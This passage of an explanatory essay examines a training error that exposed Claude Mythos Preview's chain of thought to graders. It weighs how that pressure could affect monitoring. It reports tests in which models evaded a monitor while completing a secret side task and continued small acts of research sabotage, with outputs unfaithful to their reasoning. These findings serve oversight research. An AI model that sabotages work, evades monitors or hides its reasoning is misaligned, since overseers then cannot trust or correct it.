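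The 8% is a share of episodes, so it can't be compared directly with the strength of a penalty in an experiment. The pressure in those episodes depended on how the grader treated the reasoning. There would have been none if it ignored the reasoning, but there could have been a good deal if it marked down every suspicious remark.

Some results limit what effects the error could have had. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did no worse. This is evidence against a private code in its mathematical reasoning, but the test would not detect anything the model had stopped writing down. In another test, the model had to complete a secret side task while avoiding detection by a monitor. Among attempts with long chains of thought, it succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The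 error could have caused this increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the obvious models to compare with Mythos Preview, but the same error had affected both. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which the models had to continue work that already contained small acts of research sabotage. An earlier version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output was much more likely than theirs to be unfaithful to its reasoning. If the exposure had made all three models equally prone to this, the comparison would not show that effect. The remaining difference could come from greater capability, a stronger reaction to the same exposure, or something else in training.

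Going back one more release would not necessarily help. Redwood Research describes an earlier, separate error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had been unclear internally about whether it wanted to prevent this.

Researchers could instead compare Mythos Preview across areas of work, since the error affected only some of them. A commenter on Redwood's post wondered whether the model has better control over its chain of thought in software engineering than in the three exposed areas. But the areas differ in many other ways, and the model might have carried a habit from one to another. Comparison with an earlier model could correct for the differences between areas, if there were one without the exposure.

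A matched run would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic could, at considerable cost, train Mythos Preview again from the same starting point with the error fixed. This would measure the effect of the error, but it would not produce a model whose reasoning had never been under pressure. Early in training, Anthropic has its models imitate transcripts from earlier models, which had imitated still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also passed some of the imitation data for Mythos Preview through filters that could read the chain of thought.

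Suppose a monitor catches 60% of some behaviour in the released model and 65% in a matched run without the error. The error then accounts for 5 percentage points. If the monitor would have caught 80% in a model whose earlier generations had not been under pressure, that pressure accounts for another 15 points. The matched run could not reveal this loss because it would inherit it. Anthropic would have to retrain the whole line of models to measure it.

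Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that the accidents were not the main influence. He guesses that Anthropic's models put considerably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because training has in effect optimized against it. He thinks much of this pressure probably came through training on the output, because Claude models do not separate their reasoning sharply from their answers and sometimes think in the answer. He also considers it plausible that the transcripts they imitate reflect reasoning that earlier models did without writing it down. If he is right, even a complete record of what the graders saw would not show most of the cause.
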